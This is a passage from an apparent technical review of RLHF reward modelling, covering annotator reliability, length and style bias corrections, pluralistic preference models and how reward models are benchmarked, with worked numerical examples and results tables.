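Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. It can distinguish an answer that everyone rates at 1 from one that half rate at 3 and half at −1, although both average 1. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The method detected the conflict, and favouring answers with less spread in their scores made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers when prompts were adversarial. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also keeps disagreement in the data, by using the share of annotators who prefer each answer. Neither approach by itself shows whether a disagreement comes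 from values or mistakes.

A more direct alternative is a reward model for each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer, a system that always gives it disappoints the other 49% every time. Their model learns a set of features φ shared by everyone and a set of weights for each person h:

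reward for h = w_h1 φ1 + w_h2 φ2 + … + w_hd φd.

New users need to compare only a few pairs, because the features stay fixed and only each user's own weights are fitted. The scaled model is the special case where one person's weights are a multiple of another's, so people can differ in how consistently they choose but not in what they want. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes using a panel of such personal models to vote on possible answers. Developers could then inspect and change the voting rule, which they can't easily do when the votes are pooled in one reward.

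Individual reward models can make the opposite mistake and treat an annotator's lack of knowledge as a preference. In the running example, annotators who can't check an answer choose as if correctness were worth 0 and length 0.5. A personal model fitted to their choices would therefore give correctness no weight and score long, wrong answers above short, correct ones. To find out whether annotators don't value correctness or just can't judge it, a developer needs evidence from outside the votes, such as whether an annotator changes her choice after learning the right dose.

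### Can the votes reveal a minority?

Looking for groups of dissenters is one way to avoid dismissing them individually. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users watching a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The spectral weights calculated from their votes on 100 pairs of clips separated the two groups, with the minority's weights mostly below zero. An automatic clustering method found two groups in a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40. Separate labels for each group had error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

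The separation disappeared when the clips came from a robot with more training. In its best attempts, the robot both ran and jumped well, so the two groups preferred the same clips. The method can detect a minority only if the dataset contains pairs on which its members would choose differently from the majority. It also requires every user to judge every pair, and hardly any language model datasets are collected that way.

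Finding a minority doesn't explain why it disagrees. Annotators who want the robot to jump would have negative weights, and so would pharmacists outnumbered by people with a false belief about doses. Still, a developer who knows that such a group exists can investigate its reasons before reducing its influence.

### Do experts and crowdworkers choose differently?

MultiPref should be a good place to look for an informed minority because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, its experts have a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Its annotators disagree a lot. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies about 39% of MultiPref's pairs as having diverging preferences and reports an agreement of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

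*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts' labels with crowdworkers'. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the comparisons, so a degree in the subject doesn't guarantee agreement. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, counting ties. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those comparisons.

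Reversals at this rate don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards or knowledge. If all four annotators independently picked the better answer 80% of the time and never reported ties, the expert pair and the crowdworker pair would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the comparisons where each pair's two members agreed. One way to test for a difference between the groups would be to regroup the same annotators into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether reversals become less common.

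Jha found a similar reversal rate in MT-Bench, a smaller dataset of chatbot comparisons. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons. Both groups had relevant qualifications, so a lack of expertise is not the obvious explanation. Neither analysis compares the labels with verified answers, so neither can show that the experts were right more often.

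There is some evidence that MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers differ systematically. Jha had three open language models judge a sample of the comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown, but Jha suggests the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data. A method like RE-PO, which estimates annotators' reliability partly from their agreement with a language model, could therefore rate experts as less reliable than crowdworkers.

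## Are there better remedies than modelling reliability?

Estimating reliability is difficult, and a bad estimate can give little or no weight to the annotators who know most. Developers can instead remove a known bias from the reward, such as a bias toward longer responses, assume that a fixed share of labels is wrong, or change how they collect labels so that fewer are wrong.

### Taking length out of the reward

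The method of Cai and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026, adds training pairs in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose an annotator chose a 200-word answer. The method adds a limit of 150 words to the prompt and trains the reward model to score the answer lower under this new prompt than under the original. For the rejected answer, it adds a limit that the answer meets, and trains the model to score the answer higher with the limit than without. If x is the original prompt, x1 the prompt with the broken limit and x2 the prompt with the limit met, the added losses are

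−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x1, chosen)) and −log σ(r(x2, rejected) − r(x, rejected)).

These are ordinary Bradley-Terry losses that compare prompts instead of answers, so the method is called the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model. To reduce them, the network has to compare an answer's length with the limit. Cai and colleagues hypothesise that a network that has learned to detect length explicitly will rely less on length as a shortcut for quality. No term in the loss penalises long answers, so only experiments can show whether this happens.

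In their test, GPT-4o rewrote each pair of answers twice, making the chosen answer longer in one version and shorter in the other while keeping the meaning of both. A model that always preferred the longer answer would score 50%. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Base model | Standard | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
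| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

Leaving out either kind of added pair dropped accuracy back to 50–59%. With only the added pairs for chosen answers, the model learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it.

How much the correction helped the final language model depended on the training method. A small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning beat its starting point in 40% of comparisons when it used the standard 7B reward model and in 49% when it used the corrected one, so the correction mostly prevented damage. With DPO, the correction raised the Llama model's win rate from 43% to 64%. A language model judged the comparisons in both tests.

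The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, but Cai and colleagues generate the new ones without annotators or another language model. The reward model can also still take length into account when it is part of quality, such as when a user asks for at least 300 words.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measure the bias before removing it. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network that sees only an answer's length and predicts its reward. The fitted curve rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. An older remedy, subtracting a fixed amount per token, would therefore overcharge long answers. Training then alternates between refitting the curve and updating the reward model, whose loss is now

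Bradley-Terry loss + |correlation between the rewards and the curve's predictions|.

A standard reward model based on Gemma2-9B agreed with the human label 81% of the time when the human chose the longer answer and 48% when the human chose the shorter one. After the correction, it agreed 69% and 66% of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the gain on pairs where the shorter answer was chosen was offset by the loss on pairs where the longer one was, which made up 58% of the test set. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers from a Qwen model, the correction raised the length-corrected win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN.

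This correction assumes that reward and length should be unrelated, which Zhao and colleagues themselves question, since people often prefer more detail. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. If a correct answer is worth 2 more than an incorrect one, long answers deserve an average reward 0.4 higher for correctness alone. Removing the correlation completely would deduct 0.4 from every long answer, including the correct ones. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested made a similar mistake with padded correct answers.

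*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a reward model's scores without retraining it, using an estimate of the bias from a batch of answers the model has already scored. This takes less compute than retraining, but correcting for length alone can also wrongly penalise answers that are long for a good reason.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate length from information by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways. The first changes an answer's length but keeps its meaning. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length, Kim and colleagues conclude that length decided the first comparison and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. The second keeps the length but damages the content, for example by removing details or substituting information, and the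 model learns to prefer the original.

This method can still reward extra information, so it suits cases where longer answers are better because they contain more. However, it requires a rewriter that preserves meaning and a reward model that scores content well when lengths are equal. It also requires generating many more pairs. From 50,000 original pairs, Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 and used 412,286 for training.

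They retrained an existing three-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs. On Chatbot Arena comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is still no better than chance. On RewardBench 2, factuality rose from 36% to 46%, but mathematics fell from 35% to 24% and precise instruction following from 28% to 20%. The paper gives the original model's average over five categories as 25.0%, but the category scores average 29.3%, so the retrained model's 27.6% is a small loss overall.

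Removing length bias may explain little of the gain in factuality. Pairs with damaged content directly train the model to score substituted facts lower, so GPT-4o-mini was in effect supplying labels about facts. The reported scores come from training on both kinds of pair together, so they don't show how much each effect contributed.

### What remains after length is gone

Removing length from the reward does not undo annotators' factual mistakes. In the running example, suppose the correct answer is longer than the wrong one as often as it is shorter, and the dataset also has an equal number of pairs that differ only in length. The table shows the weights a model with one β would learn, before and after a correction that forces the weight on length to zero.

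| Annotators who cannot check | Correctness and length, standard | Correctness and length, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 80% | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0 |

When 80% of annotators cannot check correctness, the standard model ranks a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one. The correction reverses this ranking without any information about the annotators, which is an advantage over reliability models, since those require knowing or estimating who can check. But the correction leaves the weight on correctness at 0.3, when its true value is 2. If annotators also like a confident tone and give it a weight of 0.5, a confident wrong answer will still beat a cautious correct one. The developer would then have to remove the effect of tone, followed by that of any other feature annotators turned to.

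Formatting is easier to correct than tone. A program can strip bold text from an answer without changing its claims, so it would be simple to make pairs for a correction like that of Kim and colleagues. But removing "I'm not sure" from an answer about a drug dose changes the information the patient gets. A reward model that ignored tone would give honest doubt and unjustified certainty the same score.

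Developers can combine either correction with a reliability model, because the correction changes what the reward may depend on and the reliability model changes how much each label counts. If they remove length and also set β = 0 for the labels of annotators who can't check correctness, in the comparisons where it differs, the weight on correctness rises to 1.9. Length then gets no weight, although everyone in the example values it at 0.5.

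### One flip rate for every label

Robust DPO, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, assumes that labels flip at random and changes the DPO loss to correct for this. If every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, the following loss makes the correction:

[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded choice) − ε × loss(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average over the random flips, the loss for the true choice gets a weight of (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε and cancels the denominator. The loss for the opposite choice gets a weight of zero. With enough labels, training therefore gives the same result as it would without the flips.

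For an individual comparison, an answer that won a share p of the labels counts as having won (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, a share of 60% becomes 67%, and a share of 40% becomes 33%. The correction multiplies every share's distance from 50% by the same factor, so for any ε below 0.5 it can't change which answer is ahead.

The correction works if annotators press the wrong button equally often on every question, but it fails when errors concentrate on hard factual questions. The table shows the correction applied to the original running example, which has pairs that differ only in length and pairs that compare a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one. The annotators in this example value correctness four times as much as length.

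| ε | Correctness and length, 50% cannot check | Ratio | Correctness and length, 80% cannot check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 and 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 and 1.4 | 0.8 |

Raising ε inflates both weights but barely changes their ratio, because the two kinds of pair need different values of ε. On pairs that differ only in length, annotators make no errors beyond the usual Bradley-Terry randomness, so ε should be 0. On the factual comparisons, when half the annotators can't check the facts, the labels look as if 35% had been flipped. When 80% can't check, the labels look as if 55% had been flipped, and the loss would have to reverse them to recover the right answer. A uniform ε of 0.55 would reverse every label in the dataset, including the accurate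 ones about length.

The correction is easy to apply because the developer only has to choose ε and needs no record of who gave each label. It strengthens both legitimate and illegitimate preferences for length or tone. Combining it with a reliability model means letting ε differ between annotators or pairs. This gives a correctness-channel model like Crowd-BT or FA-DPO, and the developer has to estimate the extra parameters, as in those models.

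### Choosing who answers

A developer who is still collecting labels can send each comparison to the annotator whose answer would be most useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Their algorithm is given each teacher's β, draws comparisons at random, and sends each one to the teacher whose reply is expected to improve the reward estimate most. They find the best choice is often a comparatively irrational teacher.

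One possible reason comes from the Fisher information formula, β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ). At a reward gap of 2, a label from a teacher with β = 1 carries 0.10 units of information about the gap's size, while a label from a teacher with β = 3 carries only 0.02. The more rational teacher picks the better answer 99.8% of the time and would answer almost identically if the gap were 4. For a given gap, information is highest when βΔ is about 2.4, which corresponds to a teacher who chooses correctly about 92% of the time.

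The occasional errors of a teacher with a low β are informative because they become rarer as the gap between the two answers grows. Someone who can't check a dose guesses however large the gap is, so the usefulness of a low-β teacher's errors is not a reason to ask laypeople about medicine. If the aim is only to find out which of two answers is better, a higher β always helps.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) extend this line of work in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. In a 2023 version of the paper, they account for the price of each query as well as the teacher's rationality, and they give a procedure for estimating β instead of assuming that it is known. Their case study applies the method to vaccine testing. Price also matters for language models, because a pharmacist's time costs more than a crowdworker's. When gaps are small, the value of a label grows with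 the square of β, so an expert with β = 3 is better value than annotators with β = 1 if her labels cost less than nine times as much as theirs. If a comparison depends on a fact that crowdworkers can't check, collecting more of their labels can't replace the expert's.

Selecting annotators doesn't remove the influence of their tastes. If the chosen experts prefer thorough answers or a cautious tone, the reward model learns to score these qualities highly, which is right only if the eventual users share those preferences. Selection can also be combined with a reliability model, since the β values needed to choose the next annotator can come from the labels collected so far. The Expertise Problem showed how much selection can help when those values are exact.

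### Sending some comparisons to an AI

Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2025 to send some comparisons to people and others to a language model. The router has to predict which of the two would judge a comparison better before either has labelled it. That prediction is itself an estimate of reliability, used to choose who labels each comparison instead of to weight the labels afterwards.

Suppose 80% of annotators can't check the facts, and a language model can check them in 60% of comparisons. When they can't check, both favour the longer answer. Routing the factual comparisons to the language model raises the share of correct choices from 47% to 64%, and the reward model's weight on correctness from 0.4 to 1.1. But asking the same language model again usually repeats its error, whereas a second person may be able to check a dose that the first couldn't. Routing also passes on the language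 model's biases, such as GPT-4's strong preference for bold text in the data of Zhang and colleagues. A reliability model could treat the language model as one more annotator, with a different β for each subject.

### Easy questions and AI assistants

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists two further proposals: asking annotators only questions they can easily answer, and giving them an AI assistant. According to the paper, it is unclear how practical or scalable either would be.

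Asking only easy questions has the same effect on the reward as setting β = 0 for the hard ones, which restored the true weight on correctness in the running example. It also saves the developer the cost of labelling the hard questions. However, the reward model then learns the value of length and tone only from easy questions, and that value may not suit hard ones, where a longer explanation or an admission of doubt may be more useful. The model must also score correct answers above incorrect ones on hard questions without having any labels for them.

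An AI assistant can make hard questions easier, but its mistakes affect many annotators at once. Suppose half the annotators can't check the facts themselves and believe an assistant that is right 80% of the time, while the others ignore it. The correct, short answer wins 67% of the labels from those who rely on the assistant, up from 38%, and the overall weight on correctness rises from 0.9 to about 1.6. But when the assistant is wrong, the correct answer wins only 45% of all labels, down from 60% without it. If the assistant's mistakes cluster in one subject, the reward model can learn the wrong answers for that subject.

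A reliability model could lower β in subjects where the assistant is often wrong, if the developer has gold labels to identify those subjects. Agreement between annotators would help little, because people who follow the same assistant agree with each other even when it is wrong. An assistant that explains why one answer is better can also influence annotators' judgements of length and tone, so the labels may reflect its preferences as well as its knowledge.

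### How the remedies compare

Most direct comparisons are between methods of the same kind. The three new length corrections all outperformed ODIN on their main tests, but they used different base models and datasets, so their scores don't show which is best. None of the three experiments included a reliability model. ODIN's results vary widely between studies. In the reinforcement learning test by Kim and colleagues, ODIN had a length-corrected win rate of 12%, compared with 17% for the model before reinforcement learning and 37% for their own method.

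Hosseini and colleagues compare annotator-level trust with two methods that work on individual comparisons: RIME, which looks for labels that are likely to be wrong, and MCP, which creates additional preference examples to dilute them. Trust did clearly better when one simulated annotator reversed every choice. Knowing who gave a label helps most in that case, which has little in common with annotators who judge style correctly but get doses wrong.

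## How should these reward models be evaluated?

Developers usually test these reward models by holding back some of the preference labels and counting how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. This test is circular if the same annotators supplied the training and test labels, because both sets then contain the same kinds of mistakes, and a model can score well by reproducing them.

In the running example, when 80% of annotators can't check correctness, the short, correct answer wins 47% of its comparisons with a long, wrong one. A reward model with the true weights always scores the correct answer higher, so it agrees with 47% of these labels, while a model that always scores the longer answer higher agrees with 53%. Measuring agreement with these labels therefore ranks the worse model first, and adding more labels makes that wrong ranking more certain.

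Scoring predicted probabilities instead of counts doesn't help. When half the annotators can't check the answers, the correct answer wins 60% of these comparisons. The standard model predicts 60% and has a log loss of 0.67, which is better than the true reward's log loss of 0.81 from predicting 82%.

Held-out labels can still be used to test whether annotators differ, because an extended model predicts each annotator's choices separately. When 80% of annotators are unable to check, a model that treats them as guessing and the others as having β = 1 has a log loss of 0.65 on the conflicting pairs, compared with 0.69 for a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. This improvement is evidence that annotators differ, but not that the reward is right, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β gives the same loss.

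### Setting correctness against style

Gold labels remove annotators' mistakes from the test, but the choice of pairs still matters. If both answers have the same length, a reward model with any positive weight on correctness ranks them correctly, so weights of 0.4 and 2 would both score 100%. The test also needs pairs in which the wrong answer looks better.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer, so the reward model couldn't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. For general knowledge, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers and checked them against known solutions or unit tests.

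GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is the accuracy on comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal accuracy is for those where the styles match, and Hard accuracy is for those where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

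In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It scored the correct answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a factual error, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a clause to the incorrect answer then raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66.

The three accuracies can give a rough estimate of the weights behind such scores. Suppose the score gap between two answers is the sum of a weight c on correctness, a weight s on style, and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Then

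Easy = Φ(c + s), Normal = Φ(c), Hard = Φ(c − s).

Normal accuracy gives c, and half the distance between Easy and Hard on the Φ scale gives s. The table applies this to published scores. The first two rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the other three come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which describes a method for removing bias from reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness, c | Style, s |
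|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before bias removal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after bias removal | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.07 | 0.44 |

The model with the best average in 2024 gave style about as much weight as correctness. SOLAR had the highest Hard accuracy among the top twenty models that year, apparently because it penalized elaborate answers. A developer who reports only Hard accuracy could mistake that penalty for an ability to recognize correct answers.

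Removing bias from the Gemma model raised its Hard accuracy by 10 points, and almost all of the gain came from a lower weight on style. A length correction should produce this pattern, whereas a reliability model should also raise Normal accuracy, because it is meant to raise the weight on correctness. These estimates are rough because they combine four subjects and measure the weights in units of each model's own error.

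Reward models now score much higher on RM-Bench than they did in 2024. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Since the average weights the three accuracies equally, the model's Hard accuracy must be at least 78%. The model's developers reached this score by training on a very large, curated preference dataset, so a new method has to improve on the results of careful data selection as well as on the standard loss.

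No accuracy measure can detect overcorrection. In the running example, a model that weights correctness at 2 and one that weights it at 4.6 would both reach 100% on all three measures. A developer can tell them apart by scoring all the versions of each answer and comparing the average effect of correctness on the score with the average effect of length. The right ratio between the two effects has to come from people who know the facts.

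### Measuring correctness and preference together

A benchmark can also measure correctness and human preference separately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced one that does, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE's preference half has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Its correctness half has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, with 32 answers to each prompt from the same language model. The mistakes in these answers are ones the model made on its own, whereas the factual errors in RM-Bench are deliberate.

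The best reward model in the comparison, Athene-RM-70B, chose the correct answer in 69% of pairs and agreed with 67% of the human votes. It chose correctly in only 59% of pairs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A baseline that chose by length alone was correct in 46% of pairs overall.

On the programming tasks, however, the length baseline was correct only 31% of the time. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would have been right about 69% of the time, better than all but one of the models in the comparison. A length penalty could therefore raise accuracy on checkable tasks without teaching the reward model anything about programming. Reporting the length baseline for each task would make this visible.

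If a reliability model works, its score on the correctness half should rise. Its agreement with the votes might rise or fall because some voters miss factual errors, so lower agreement would not mean that the method had failed. But lower agreement on comparisons that any voter can judge, such as whether a poem is in the requested language, would be a bad sign.

### RewardBench 2 and newer benchmarks

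*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench's pairs with sets of four answers. In most of its tests only one of the four is correct, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that scores the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it first only 73% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent. This partly explains why leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

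The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For the 475 factuality prompts, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed, then spot-checked the results. This procedure probably removes many of the questions that are hardest to judge, where annotator expertise matters most. It also keeps any error that both judges share.

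A category called Ties comes closer to measuring weights. It contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among correct ones. In the running example, the true weights pass this test because the lowest-scored correct answer is 1.5 points above the highest-scored wrong one, while the correct answers differ by only 0.5. With the standard model's weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is only 0.4, which is less than the spread, so the model fails even though it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The actual Ties questions are easy to judge, so they don't test this property on questions that few annotators know enough to judge.

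Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the 2025 RewardBench 2 results with 84.1% overall and 84.6% on factuality. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% overall for a method based on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) describes RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation, but its test used pairwise comparisons, which are easier than choosing from four answers.

Newer benchmarks tend to be narrower. *IF-RewardBench* tests whether judges can tell which answers follow instructions, while *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of different users. To evaluate general reward models, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses older tests, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE. None of these benchmarks comes with training labels from annotators of known expertise, so they can show that one reward model is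 better than another, but not that better estimates of reliability are the reason.

### Do benchmark scores predict how a trained model behaves?

A reward model is useful only if it improves the language model trained with it. The check that takes the least compute is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A fuller test is to train the language model on the reward, using DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how well benchmark scores predicted the results.

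| Benchmark | Reward models | How the reward was used | Link with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 9 | DPO | Correlation of 0.77 |
| RewardBench | 9 | DPO | Negative correlation |
| RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) |
| RewardBench | 4 | PPO | Correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.51) |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best of 16 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Helps identify poor reward models only |

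Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label the same set of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a copy of that model on each set of labels, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, the best copy's rating implied that it would beat the original model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies had slightly lower ratings than the original, though the differences were within the margin of error.

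Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than accuracy on correctness. But the ratings also came from human preferences, so the same circularity arises at a later stage. If voters can't check an answer, a language model trained to please them will win votes whether or not its answers are right. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, their correlation with the preference measures fell slightly, while their correlation with the correctness measures didn't change.

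Malik and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers for most of their tests. The 0.87 correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 performance is strong, and factuality was the most predictive category. But best-of-N selection closely resembles the benchmark, since in both the reward model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers to raise the reward, and can produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

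Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced language models of similar quality when used in PPO training, raising the average score on nine tasks from 54 to around 60. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that training a good language model often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. A modest gain in a reward model's benchmark score may therefore have no visible effect on the language model trained with it.

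When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model built from a different base model, performance often dropped sharply, even if the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. A test of a reliability method should therefore use the same base model throughout, because this effect could otherwise hide the method's contribution.

The evidence for RM-Bench is thinner, because Liu and colleagues used only four reward models and the correlation was not statistically significant. From the same four, they also report that language models were less biased towards style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), RMB's developers found only a weak correlation between pairwise accuracy on their benchmark, which covers 49 real-world scenarios, and the quality of the resulting alignment. Malik and colleagues point out that such correlations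 depend on the tasks a researcher chooses, so the figures in the table don't show which benchmark is best.

### Calibration

A reward model also predicts how often people will choose each answer, and calibration measures how well those predictions match people's choices. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins and averages the difference between the predicted and observed shares, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies this measure to several methods that estimate the uncertainty of each reward. Their calibration errors on RewardBench were below 0.1, although smaller models tended to be overconfident when they predicted a strong preference for one answer. The study did not test whether better calibration improves a language model trained with the reward model.

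For reliability models, the calibration result depends on whose labels the developer uses. In the running example, the standard model is perfectly calibrated on the mixed labels. Even the true reward looks badly calibrated against gold labels, because it predicts 82% for a comparison in which the gold label always favours the correct answer.

The most informative labels come from annotators who the developer knows, from outside evidence, can check the answers. These annotators choose the correct answer 82% of the time, as the true reward predicts. The standard model predicts 60%, and the overcorrected model with a weight of 4.6 predicts 98%. Unlike accuracy, comparing the predicted and observed rates detects both predictions that are too low and predictions that are too high.

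Expected calibration error should not be the only measure, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair can have zero error if the developer includes each pair in both orders. Li also uses log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome), which both penalise such uninformative predictions. Li fits the calibration on one half of the labelled data and reports results on the other half, so methods get no credit for memorising the gold labels.

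### Simulated and real annotators

In a simulation, researchers choose each annotator's β and the true reward, so they can check expertise estimates directly. Good estimates should match the true β values as well as their order, which some of REALM's estimates don't do.

The choice of simulated annotators can also make the problem look easier or harder than it is. Simulations commonly have unreliable annotators guess on every pair. If the 80% who can't check correctness in the running example guessed, the standard model would give correctness a weight of 0.35 and length a weight of 0.10. The ratio would be 3.6, close to the true ratio of 4. When they follow length instead, the ratio is 0.7. Random guessing mostly shrinks the scale of the rewards, so a simulation built on it would not show the most important distortion, which is the change in the relative weights of correctness and length.

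Many of the experiments in earlier sections have a related limitation, because the researchers generated errors of the kind their method assumes. A more demanding simulation would include annotators who favor longer responses when they can't check the answers, know more about some subjects than others, and share some false beliefs.

Developers need to test the method on real people. They could measure each annotator's expertise with a separate set of gold-labelled questions and compare the results with the expertise parameter β that the method estimates from their preferences. The questions should be as hard as the comparisons and should not be included in the training data.

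### When the same language model scores and grades

Using the same language model to estimate reliability and judge the final result creates another circular test. Suppose a standard reward model favours the correct answer on 85% of questions, while the language model that scores reliability is right on 80%, with independent errors. A new reward model trained with those scores reproduces the language model's judgements, so its accuracy is only 80%. If the language model then grades both reward models, the standard one will score 71% and the new one 100%, so a 5-point loss in accuracy will appear as a 29-point gain.

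In their work on search results, Schmidt and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.017 against answers from the language model that had supplied the judgements, and 0.054 against grades from 46 outside human annotators. The annotators had degrees in the relevant subjects and saw neither the model's scores nor the existing relevance labels. An error of 0.054 is still small, but a developer who checked only against the language model's answers would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

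Choosing a grader from another model family reduces the risk of shared errors, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Benchmarks can have the same problem. If the model that scores reliability resembles the two models that set the factuality labels in RewardBench 2, a higher score may partly reflect its agreement with those models. Grading with programs, verified reference answers or people who know the subject is safer.

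### A minimal test

A convincing test could be fairly small, but it needs comparisons from several subjects, such as medicine, law and programming, with answers sampled from the language model the developer plans to train. Some pairs should contain a correct and a wrong answer of similar length, some a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, and some two answers that differ only in style.

Real annotators, some trained in each subject and some not, would judge overlapping sets of pairs, and the developer would record who gave each label and how long it took. Specialists or programs would provide gold labels by establishing which answers are correct. Some annotators would then judge a sample of the pairs again after learning the facts, to show what they prefer when fully informed, including how much they value length. The developer would need to keep these second judgments and the gold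 labels out of training, except for a small separate set used for tuning.

About 1,000 test pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within 3 percentage points. With 21 test questions, as in the smaller experiment by Horter and colleagues, the margin of error is about 20 points.

Every reward model in the comparison should start from the same base model and use the same labels. The baselines should include:

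- the standard Bradley-Terry model
- the standard model with a length correction
- a single flip rate for all labels
- a standard model trained only on labels from the subject experts
- if a language model supplies the reliability scores, a reward model trained directly on that model's own preferences

The last baseline shows whether the human labels add anything. Training on the informed choices for a separate set of pairs would estimate the best achievable result.

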